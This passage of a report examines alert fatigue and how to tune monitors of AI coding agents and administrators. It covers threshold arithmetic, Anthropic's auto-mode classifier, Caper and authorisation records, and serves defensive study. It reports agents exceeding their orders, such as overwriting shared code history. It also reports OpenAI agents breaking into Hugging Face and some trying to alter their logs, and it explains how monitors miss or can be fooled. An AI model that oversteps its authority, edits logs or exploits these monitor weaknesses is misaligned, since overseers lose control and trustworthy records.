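The company's experiment is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, described in a later section, blocked 937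 of the same commands, or 89%.

The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so human approval would have added very little as a second check in this setting.

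The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. Alert fatigue may explain the drop. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve things from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in each group.

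Even early on, the testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. They had not had much time to form a habit, so fatigue cannot explain all the misses. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, since the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose. Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous but does not list them in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

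With so many testers, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. A larger doubt is that Anthropic commissioned the study of its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Another is that paid testers may not behave like developers working on their own company's database. Those developers might read prompts more carefully, or less carefully because they know the project and expect the agent to get it right.

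The company has some evidence from real use that points the same way. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and flagged sessions are not typical. All this makes it fairly likely that people who approve a long run of prompts miss most of the dangerous ones, but the exact rate for working developers is still unknown.

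### When needless alarms did less damage than expected

Some good evidence suggests that not every needless alert wears away trust. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Three groups had a system that warned of collisions, and a fourth had none. Every driver met five critical situations that required action and 12 milder ones that did not, such as a parking car that straightened up or a vehicle that drifted briefly into the lane.

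The first warning system sounded only in the five critical situations. The second also sounded in the 12 milder ones, where the driver could see the reason but did not need help. The third sounded in the five critical situations and at 12 points where nothing was happening, so those 12 alarms seemed random. The second and third systems were equally inaccurate, with 12 of each system's 17 alarms unneeded. Afterwards, the drivers rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

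| Warning system | Needless alarms | How often drivers braked at them | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | – | 3.3 |
| Unneeded but understandable alarms | 12 | 82% | 3.8 |
| Unexplained false alarms | 12 | 35% | 2.5 |

Drivers trusted the system with understandable alarms about as much as the accurate one, and trusted both more than the system with unexplained alarms. In four of the five critical situations, where the danger developed gradually, drivers who had received understandable alarms braked more often than any other group, including the one with the accurate system. Drivers who had received unexplained alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning system. The understandable alarms seem to have made people more responsive to the real ones.

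The result has limits. In the fifth critical situation, where a parked car pulled out suddenly, the systems made no significant difference, and collisions were rare in all groups. With 16 drivers in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Lees and Lee also warn that drivers might come to find understandable alarms annoying over time, which a drive of less than half an hour would not reveal.

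Another simulator study, *Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, found that distracted drivers responded to a less reliable system's alarms by leaving more distance to the car in front. More reliable versions led drivers to depend too much on the warnings and follow more closely. Reducing needless alarms therefore does not always improve safety, because people may stop watching for danger themselves.

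Evidence from working professionals is rarer. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect among air traffic controllers, whose software warns them when two aircraft may come too close. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. If controllers learned to ignore the system because of false alerts, facilities with more false alerts should have had more true alerts that controllers answered late or not at all. The researchers found neither this pattern nor more cases of aircraft coming too close at those facilities. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

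This is operational data about trained people, so it deserves considerable weight. But five facilities are not many for such a comparison, and a 47% false-alert rate is low by a security team's standards. The rate can also be much higher in air traffic control. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. Errors in combining data on aircraft positions were part of the cause. Controllers at the five facilities coped when about half of their alerts were false, which does not show that they would cope if 99 in 100 were.

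The controllers' early responses may matter more than the rate. The controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could usually see and judge for themselves what the alert was about. The night analyst does not normally watch the database, and learns about the deletion from the alert.

Air traffic controllers' behaviour can also be used to estimate how many alerts are needless, without asking anyone to label them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the duration of alerts, the share that got a response and the timing of those responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities were a nuisance. This takes little extra work because the data already exist. Security teams should be careful about copying it, however. If tired analysts ignore real alerts, a method that treats unanswered alerts as needless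 will wrongly count those alerts as false alarms.

### What this implies for benign triggers

The alert on the migration is closer to the understandable alarms in the simulator than to the random ones, at least for the administrator, who knows that a large deletion is under way and can see why a monitor would react to it. The analyst sees the same alert but not the order behind it. If nobody explains what the deletion was for, a year of such alerts may look almost random to the analyst. A benign trigger could then reduce the analyst's trust in the monitor without affecting the administrator's. Telling the analyst afterwards who ordered the work would take little effort and might prevent some of that loss of trust.

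Benign triggers may do harm even when people understand them. Permission prompts are easy enough to understand, because each one shows a command that the agent is trying to run, yet Anthropic's testers still approved most of the dangerous ones. The most likely reason for the difference is the effort of checking. A driver can look through the windscreen and a controller can look at the radar, but a developer has to read a line of code and work out what it would do. When Dixon and colleagues used a gauge that was hard to read, people answered slowly and accepted a third of the false alarms. None of these experiments varied only the effort of checking, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

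Lees and Lee recommend that designers put more effort into removing false alarms than unnecessary ones. For maintaining trust, this seems right for the company too. A rule that mistakes a table for sale for an attack on the database should be fixed before one that correctly reports every migration. But the benign triggers take up just as much of the analyst's time, and they may well be the larger share of the queue. A survey of trust would not measure that time, and its results could look good while people were missing most of what they were meant to catch.

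Trust also has a downside, because people who trust a monitor may act on its needless alerts. The drivers who understood the needless alarms braked at 82% of them, which only slows a car a little. An analyst who trusts the monitor in the same way might suspend the administrator's account before investigating, and the needless alert would then disrupt the operator's work.

### What the operator loses

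The best measure of delay is the time from when the monitor stopped the work until the work resumed. In the opening example that is 55 minutes, which nobody would find in the analyst's records. The company should also note how many people were waiting and whether the job missed its scheduled time, since a migration that overruns by an hour may have to wait for another weekend.

Anthropic reports that, among its business customers who adopted the classifier, those using it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This suggests that waiting for approval slows developers down noticeably, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Developers who choose to let an agent run unattended may differ from the others in many ways, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful work.

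Feeling accused is harder to measure because logs don't record it. An administrator who gets a call from the security team at 1:40 a.m. about "data theft" could feel accused however polite the analyst is, and more so if the monitor has also messaged the administrator's manager in case the account was stolen.

After each contact, the company would only need to ask the operator whether they understood why the alert had fired and whether they felt suspected of wrongdoing. The answers should go to someone outside the security team, since people may not want to complain to those who can suspend their accounts. Counting each operator's alerts on authorised work would also help, because a company-wide average hides the few people who get most of the calls.

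Workarounds may be the most serious effect of alerts on operators because they also weaken the monitor, and they are easier to count than resentment. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. (It is not entirely clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) It also reports that 62% had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

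Some of this is legitimate use of settings the product offers, such as a narrow rule that lets an agent run a project's tests without asking. Some of the sessions without prompts may also have run on isolated machines where little could go wrong. The numbers don't show why people changed their settings. Still, Anthropic says that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the classifier because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A broad rule that someone writes out of irritation stays in force afterwards, including on the night of the migration.

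Workarounds also distort the other measures. Once a developer has switched the prompts off, the company counts fewer prompts and records no delay, so the monitor seems less of a burden. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. A company that counts alerts but not exceptions could mistake a loss of oversight for an improvement.

### What to record

The company does not need all of these from the first day, but it should collect figures before any change to the monitor so it can tell whether the change helped.

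- **Review time:** the median working time per alert and the time for the slowest tenth, checked against a few hours of observation.
- **Response time:** how long reviewers take to act on real and planted alerts, and whether this grows with the number they have already handled that shift.
- **Wrong dismissals:** the share of a random sample of closed alerts that a second reviewer would not have closed.
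- **Missed tests:** the share of planted harmful actions that people approve, early and late in a shift.
- **Delay:** how long authorised work stood still, how many people were waiting and whether the job missed its scheduled time.
- **Burden per operator:** the number of alerts on each person's authorised work, with the highest figures as well as the average.
- **Suspicion:** the share of contacted operators who understood the alert, and the share who felt accused.
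- **Workarounds:** the number of standing exceptions, how broad they are, and the share of sessions that run with prompts switched off.

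## Setting the threshold and adding a second check

Once the company knows roughly how much damage a needless alert does, it can work out the threshold, which is the probability of harm above which an alert is worth raising. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more authorised work.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given the information available to the monitor. Let C_a be the loss from a needless alert, and C_m the loss from a miss, meaning the damage that an alert would have prevented.

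- An alert wastes C_a if the action is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_a.
- Silence costs C_m if the action is harmful, so its expected loss is p × C_m.

An alert is worth raising when silence has the larger expected loss, or p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_a. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_a / (C_a + C_m)

Suppose a needless alert costs $50 in people's time and a missed theft costs $1 million. The threshold is then a theft probability of 50 / 1,000,050, or about 1 in 20,000. Other costs can give very different thresholds.

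| Cost of a needless alert | Cost of a miss | Alert when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10,000 | 1 in 201 |
| $50 | $1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| $50 | $100 million | about 1 in 2 million |
| $5,000 | $1 million | 1 in 201 |

The last row could describe an alert that also suspends the administrator's account and makes the migration miss its window. The same monitor can reasonably message the analyst on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it stops anyone's work.

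With the $50 and $1 million figures, not flagging jobs like the migration would make sense only if fewer than one in 20,000 of them involved theft. If the company runs 20 jobs a year in which someone exports a whole database and then deletes it, that means less than one theft in 1,000 years. Few security managers could be confident that theft is so rare. A well-set monitor should therefore flag the migration if it has only the information this one has, and a monitor for extreme risks will flag a lot of authorised work by design.

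Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the same formula. They weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a needless alert, which gives a threshold of 0.0909, and simulated decisions on a public network traffic dataset. They report that this threshold reduced the weighted loss by orders of magnitude compared with less suitable cut-offs. This is weak evidence for the method, because they scored the results with the same kind of unequal weighting they had used to choose the threshold, and no analysts took part.

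The point about calibration is more useful. A score is calibrated if it matches how often actions with that score are harmful, so one in ten actions that score 0.1 should be harmful. Many models' raw scores are not calibrated, and applying the formula to them gives a threshold that means little.

Calibration is hard to check at very low probabilities. The company would need about 60,000 actions with a given score, none of them harmful, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20,000 such actions are harmful. It would also have to know that none was harmful, which is difficult because missed attacks go unlabelled. The threshold is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is precise enough to justify an alert for a mass deletion and none for opening a file, but not to decide closer cases.

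### What the formula leaves out

Because the formula treats each alert separately, it can set an impractically low threshold for very costly events. In the running example, one in 100,000 privileged actions is harmful. If a miss costs $100 million, the threshold is 1 in 2 million, which is below that base rate. The monitor would then raise an alert on every privileged action unless it had evidence that the action was harmless. That could mean 100,000 alerts a day, and nobody would read them.

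The formula also leaves out alert fatigue, because each extra alert can make reviewers less likely to respond properly to all the others.

The example shows how large this effect could be. The monitor raises about 1,000 alerts a day, of which about one is real. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of real cases when they have about 20 alerts a day, but 20% when they have 1,000. Both percentages are invented. The 20% is believable because Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. However, air traffic controllers coped well when about half of their alerts were false.

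If the catch rate falls in a straight line between those points, each extra alert lowers it by about 0.07 percentage points. With roughly one real case a day worth $1 million, each extra alert adds about $700 in expected losses, 14 times its direct cost of $50. A needless alert therefore costs about $750 in total, which raises the threshold from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,300.

The alerts in the example have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. They cleared the original threshold by a factor of 20 and now barely clear it. Even this flatters them, because the calculation still credits each real alert with preventing the full $1 million, although reviewers would miss many. (The $700 also depends on there being a real case to miss nearly every day. A company with one attack a year would lose far less attention value per alert, but its alerts would also be far less likely to be real.)

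### Limits on alarms per person

Because the value of an operator's attention is hard to measure, some industries first decide how many alarms one person can handle, then set thresholds to stay within that number. This approach is most developed in process plants such as refineries and power stations. On older control panels, each alarm needed its own light, wiring and space, so adding one often meant giving up another. Digital control systems removed that limit from the mid-1980s, and installers began routinely setting alarms at 80% and 20% of a variable's range, whether or not anyone needed them.

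Plants responded by agreeing on limits. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems published by an equipment users' association, gives benchmarks for the average rate of alarms per person during steady running.

| Average rate | EEMUA 191's judgement | Alarms in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | More than 480 |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 240 |
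| One every five minutes | Manageable | 96 |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Fewer than 48 |

The American standard ISA-18.2, first issued in 2009, sets similar targets. It treats about 150 alarms a day for each operating position as very likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most that is manageable. It also limits bursts, recommending that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. (Both documents use "operator" for the person who answers the alarm, who corresponds to the analyst in the example and not to the administrator.)

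If the company has one analyst on duty at a time, 1,000 alerts a day is one every 86 seconds. That would be too many even in a plant, where an experienced person can deal with many of the alarms in a minute or two each. Security alerts need a lower limit. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert and receives one every ten minutes has no time for anything else. Wu, Qiao and colleagues' estimate of 300 alerts a day for a team of ten is 30 per person.

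The limit on bursts matters for planned work. A migration can set off dozens of alerts within a few minutes while the daily average still looks acceptable, and a real alert from another system might arrive among them.

ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response. By that definition, a notice about a planned deletion that nobody has to act on should go into a log, not to the analyst. This rule is good, but the company can apply it only if it can tell that the deletion is the planned one.

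The plant limits are based largely on industry experience and don't account for the harm a missed incident would cause. They also don't specify which alarms to remove. A company could meet its limit by switching off the rules that fire most often, and one of those might be the only rule that would catch a thief copying the customer database.

### What a second check can do

Raising the threshold also reduces the number of alerts, but harmful actions that score just below the new threshold go unflagged. Adding a second check avoids some of these misses. It examines only the actions the first rule has flagged and decides which alerts reach a person. Because it handles about 1,000 actions a day instead of 100,000, it can be slower and more expensive than the first rule.

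Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the alerts on harmful actions and clears 98% of the alerts on harmless ones.

- Alerts on harmful actions: 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 a day.
- Alerts on harmless actions: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 a day.
- Precision: 0.94 / 20.94 ≈ 4.5%.

The detection rate falls from 99% to 94%, which looks like a step backwards until the reviewers are included.

| | First rule only | With the second check |
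|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | about 1,000 | about 21 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Review time a day, at ten minutes an alert | 167 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Detection rate of the software | 99% | 94% |
| Share of those that reviewers catch (assumed) | 20% | 90% |
| Harmful actions caught by the whole system | 20% | 85% |

On these assumptions, the second check could discard three-quarters of the real alerts and the system would still catch slightly more than before. But the result depends heavily on the invented 20%. If reviewers caught 90% of real cases even at 1,000 alerts a day, the system would catch 89% without the second check and 85% with it. The check would still save more than 160 hours of review a day but slightly reduce security. A company should measure how well its own reviewers perform at high alert volumes before it claims that fewer alerts improve detection.

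The second check's mistakes are also hard to notice. In the example, it discards about one real alert every 20 days, along with nearly 20,000 harmless ones over the same period. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen discarded alerts a day would find a real one about once a year. Random samples can show that the check is badly broken, but planted tests are a better way to measure how much it misses.

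The 95% and 98% figures must also hold for actions that the first rule has already flagged. A second check may do well on ordinary actions but poorly on these, because these look harmful. If it reads the same commands and uses similar reasoning, it will tend to repeat the first rule's mistakes. It is more likely to avoid them if it has information that the first rule lacked.

### Adding up scores before alerting

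Other alerts are one source of such information. In risk-based alerting, which security teams have used since about 2018, each alert adds to a risk score for the user or machine concerned, and the system notifies an analyst only when the total is high enough. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be unremarkable, but all three on one machine in a day could indicate an attack.

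Companies using the method have reported large improvements, such as an 80% drop in alerts, but these reports are mostly anecdotes from conference talks. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested it more carefully on eight sets of alerts, each labelled real or false. They ranked the alerts by risk instead of setting a threshold, so that an analyst could start at the top and stop when time ran out. Ranking fits well with a limit on alarms per person.

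They tried five ways of scoring an alert and a weighted combination of them. The table below gives the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For methods with a time window, it gives the best average.

| An alert scores higher if… | Average over the eight sets |
|---|---|
| its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 |
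| many alerts occur on the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| many different rules fire on the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
| alerts of its type are rare | 0.48 |
| alerts of its type do not recur at regular times | 0.57 |
| All five, weighted | 0.92 |

The researchers chose the combination's weights for each set using only the other seven sets, so 0.92 is a fair estimate of how the combination performs on new data of this kind.

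The ranking saved a lot of work on the two sets where real alerts were scarcest. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, while the top tenth by severity contained about 29. In the other, 51 of 1,819 were real, and the top tenth contained 50, compared with about eight by severity. An analyst could have skipped 90% of the alerts and missed one real alert in each set. But a single attack usually sets off many alerts, so these figures don't show what share of attacks the method would miss.

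Rarity did poorly on average, which is surprising because so many monitors treat unusual behaviour as suspicious. But its results varied widely. With a one-day window, it scored 0.99 on the set with 44 real alerts and 0.40 on the set with 51. Rarity was bound to fail on a set where 98% of the alerts came from the attack, because the attack's alerts were the common ones.

However, seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users, and the attack in the eighth, from a real company, was staged. The best results also require waiting about half an hour to see which alerts follow the one being scored, so the database might be gone before the method ranked the deletion. Using only earlier alerts avoids the wait but reduced the average from 0.92 to 0.75, little better than severity alone. Uetz and colleagues did not test the method with analysts, and they point out that people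 who distrust the ranking may keep checking the low-priority alerts.

The method could also make the migration look more suspicious. The job creates machines, downloads files, deletes databases and switches off a log, all under one account in one night. The scoring treats this variety of alerts as the best sign of an attack. Combining them into one case would save the analyst from opening each alert, but the case would probably go to the top of the queue. In the test networks, simulated users mostly browsed the web, sent email and edited files, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle large administrative jobs.

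### Checking what a command does

A second check can also look at an action's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a tool that does this for AI coding agents. When an agent proposes a command, Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network switched off. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which outside addresses it tried to reach. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

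To test whether this information mattered, the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that sees only the request and the command has almost no way to tell the two apart.

| What the approver received | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
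|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the effects, the approver prevented much of the harm only by being suspicious of everything. Asking it to predict the effects made it safer but did nothing for the harmless twins. Observing the effects nearly eliminated needless blocks. (The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks, and each ran only once, so it may be chance.)

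One case resembles the night migration. A user asked an agent to run a database migration with a standard command, which also drops three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because it would lose data without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, and the tables survived. A copy of Anthropic's auto mode allowed the original command, but the copy used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so this did not test the product Anthropic's customers use.

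Running a command in advance added only about half a second when the approver allowed it. However, the method is more limited than these results suggest. Caper can undo changes inside the workspace, but it can't recall data that has already left or restore a database on another company's servers. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to get round it. In the 102 tasks, the damage was always to a file that the request gave no reason to touch, but in the night migration, deleting the old database is part of the job. The approver could see from the observed effects what the agent had deleted, but would still need the order to know whether it should have.

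### Language models that sort alerts

Language models can also work through a security team's alert queue, looking up the user, the machine and recent events much as an analyst would, but the evidence for this is still limited. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies of AI for sorting alerts, only a small share of which had tested a system in real operations. For systems that filter alerts, the review recommends reporting how much the queue shrinks at a fixed rate of missed attacks, measured on data more recent than the system's training data. Both numbers are necessary because a filter can shrink the queue by discarding alerts about real attacks.

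Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, divided the work of investigating alerts among several language-model agents. One agent classifies the alert, others search the company's records for evidence, and another writes the verdict. If any line of investigation points to a real problem, the alert goes to a person. The researchers tested the system on data from several thousand investigations at working security centres and compared it with a single model using the same search tools.

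| | Single model with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Reported false-positive rate | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Combined score for precision and detection on alerts needing action (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Typical time per alert | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |

It is hard to tell what this would mean for the company. If 14.2% is the share of needless alerts that still reach a person, 1,000 a day would fall to 142, which is much better but still far more than the 20 in the worked example. But Wei and colleagues say they calculated the rate on alerts that the system judged to need no action, where a wrong answer would normally be a missed attack. They don't report how much work the system saved or how many attacks it missed. More than half of them work for Fluency Security, a security vendor. The results are a fair sign that looking up evidence in a structured way helps, but a company could not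 use them to choose a threshold.

According to Business Today, OpenAI also monitors its models in layers. Quick checks on a model's internal activity come first, then models review its reasoning and actions, and then agents read the whole record and decide whether a person should step in.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both false alarms and missed detections for a check in everyday use. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside its project without review. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, before they run.

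The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions never reach this slower second stage, which keeps the cost down.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Removing the tool results protects the classifier from instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a name, such as the name of a job the agent is about to cancel.

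Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had clearly asked for. This is direct evidence that a monitor needs access to users' instructions if it is to leave authorised work alone.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
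|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that, of the actions the fast filter had flagged, the reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless ones and kept the flag on about 89% of the overeager ones, where the agent had gone beyond its orders. Both rates are slightly below the 98% and 95% in the worked example. With Anthropic's rates, the company would get about 48 alerts a day instead of 21 and detect 88% of harmful actions instead of 94%.

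So a second check can help without new information if the first was designed to be quick and rough. But most of the reduction in needless blocks came with more misses, and whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one action in 10,000 is overeager, which is a guess, the reasoning stage spares about 7,800 harmless actions for each extra overeager one it lets through. A wrongful block usually just makes the agent retry once, so this is a good trade if the miss destroys a scratch file, but perhaps not if it destroys the customer database.

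The fast filter alone would still be very hard to tolerate. In a session of 200 actions, it would wrongly block about 17. Many users would probably switch it off and lose its protection.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions would have at least one wrongful block if errors are independent (1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55). In practice errors probably cluster, because a blocked agent may well try a similar command next. Fewer sessions would then have wrongful blocks, but each affected session would have more of them.

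Anthropic reports that at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block, whether right or wrong. This is consistent with the 55%, because a session with about 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a wrongful block at the same error rate, and many sessions may be that short. Anthropic had also changed the classifier in the meantime.

The miss rate is much less certain than the rate of wrongful blocks. The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Those unnoticed actions may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

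Later work suggests that more information also helps here. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement held on attacks that Apollo had kept back, where the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. These figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include the night migration.

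In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent would then overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier accepted this apparent permission without checking whether it covered an action with such wide effects. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In the night migration, the classifier would make the same mistake if it treated "delete the old copy" as permission to delete the backups.

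## Telling the monitor what has been authorised

The head of IT could have recorded the order in advance, somewhere the monitor can look it up, and specified whether "the old copy" included the backups. With this authorisation record, a monitor can ignore the planned deletion and still raise an alert when the agent starts deleting the backups. Adjusting the threshold can't do this, because the two deletions look much the same.

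### A record for the migration

An authorisation record needs to name the person who allowed the work, the exact actions, the systems, the start and end times, and the reason. A record for the night migration might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved by | The head of IT, who is responsible for both databases, on Thursday 5 November 2026 |
| Carried out by | The administrator, using an AI agent with its own account, "migration-agent" |
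| Actions | Copy every table in customers-old to customers-new, once. Then delete customers-old, provided that both databases hold the same number of records and a test search of the new one works. |
| Systems | customers-old and customers-new only. Backups are not included. |
| Valid | Sunday 8 November 2026, midnight to 5 a.m. |
| Reason | The company is moving its customer records to a new system. |
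| Questions to | The deputy head of IT, on the number in the staff directory |

The agent has its own account so that the logs separate its commands from the administrator's. The condition on the deletion gives some protection if the copy fails. Software can do little with the stated reason for the job, but a person answering an alert needs it to judge whether an unexpected step was part of the work.

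The monitor compares each of the agent's actions with the record, and there are three possible results.

| Time | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 a.m. | Copies the tables to customers-new | The action matches. The monitor logs it and alerts nobody. |
| 3:20 a.m. | Deletes the backups of customers-old | The action exceeds the scope. The alert states that the record excludes backups. |
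| 5:40 a.m. | Deletes customers-old, because the copying took longer than planned | The record has expired. The alert states that it ended at 5 a.m. |

The alert at 5:40 is probably needless, and the deputy could extend the record in a minute. A later end time would have prevented the alert, but a thief's deletion would also have matched the record during the extra time.

A match still can't reveal a mistaken order, such as one that names the wrong database.

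### What a match is worth

The odds calculation in the section on diagnosis shows how much a record of what has been authorised can help. Suppose one in 5,000 jobs that export and then delete a whole database is a theft. That rate is above that section's threshold of 1 in 20,000, so a monitor without records should raise an alert on every such job.

Now suppose that 90% of the legitimate jobs match a record and that 5% of thefts do too. The other legitimate jobs don't match because people forget to file a record or the work overruns. Some thefts match because they happen during a real migration. All these figures are invented.

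- After a match, the odds of theft are multiplied by 5% / 90%, or 1/18. The probability falls to about 1 in 90,000.
- Without a match, the odds are multiplied by 95% / 10%, or 9.5. The probability rises to about 1 in 530.

The monitor no longer needs to raise alerts for nine-tenths of these jobs, and the remaining alerts are almost ten times as likely to be real. But it misses the 5% of thefts that match.

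This works only if the operator being monitored can't write the record. Otherwise, a thief who has taken over the administrator's account could file a record for the theft. Thefts would then match about as often as honest jobs do, so the multiplier would be close to one and a match would carry almost no information. A company that kept trusting matches would be worse off than one without records, because its monitor would ignore most thefts.

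The administrator should probably still draft the record, since nobody else knows the job as well. But someone else has to approve it through a separate login, and any later change has to cancel the approval.

The same applies to the logs that the monitor compares with the record. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express, investigators found that about a fifth of these agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told the newspaper that relying on records the agents can edit is a real weakness in a monitor. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on the log of the system that receives the agent's commands.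 The agent's own account can then be checked against that log. In the migration, the monitor would use the database's log to establish what the agent deleted, because the agent's closing message might leave out the backups.

### Where the record can come from

Few companies would want to write a record from scratch for every job, and most already have partial substitutes.

| Source | What it authorises | Main weakness |
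|---|---|---|
| Change ticket | A described job | The description is often free text, which is hard to compare with a command |
| Maintenance window | Any work on a system during set hours | It also covers an intruder who acts during those hours |
| Role | Everything that a type of job may require | It shows what a person may do, but not whether anyone asked for it |
| Conversation with an AI agent | Whatever the user asked the agent to do | The user may lack the authority, and the wording may be loose |
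| Vetted-user programme | A type of work by a person whose identity or profession someone has checked | It doesn't show whose systems the person may work on |

A change ticket, the form on which staff request and approve a planned change, is the best starting point for telling the monitor about the migration. Someone other than the administrator has usually approved it before the work begins. The company would have to replace a note such as "migrate customer DB, Saturday night" with separate fields for the actions, systems and times.

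A maintenance window is easier to connect to a monitor because it specifies only a system and a time period, but it would also have silenced the alert on any backups stored on that system. Neither source handles urgent repairs well. An administrator whose server is failing at 2 a.m. will fix it first and fill in the form later, so the monitor will raise an alert during the repair, when an interruption does the most damage. Emergency overrides, which the next section covers, exist for such cases.

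A person's role is poor evidence that a particular action was authorised. An administrator's role allows them to delete databases at any time, so a monitor that treated the role as authorisation would raise no alert if a thief used the account to delete one.

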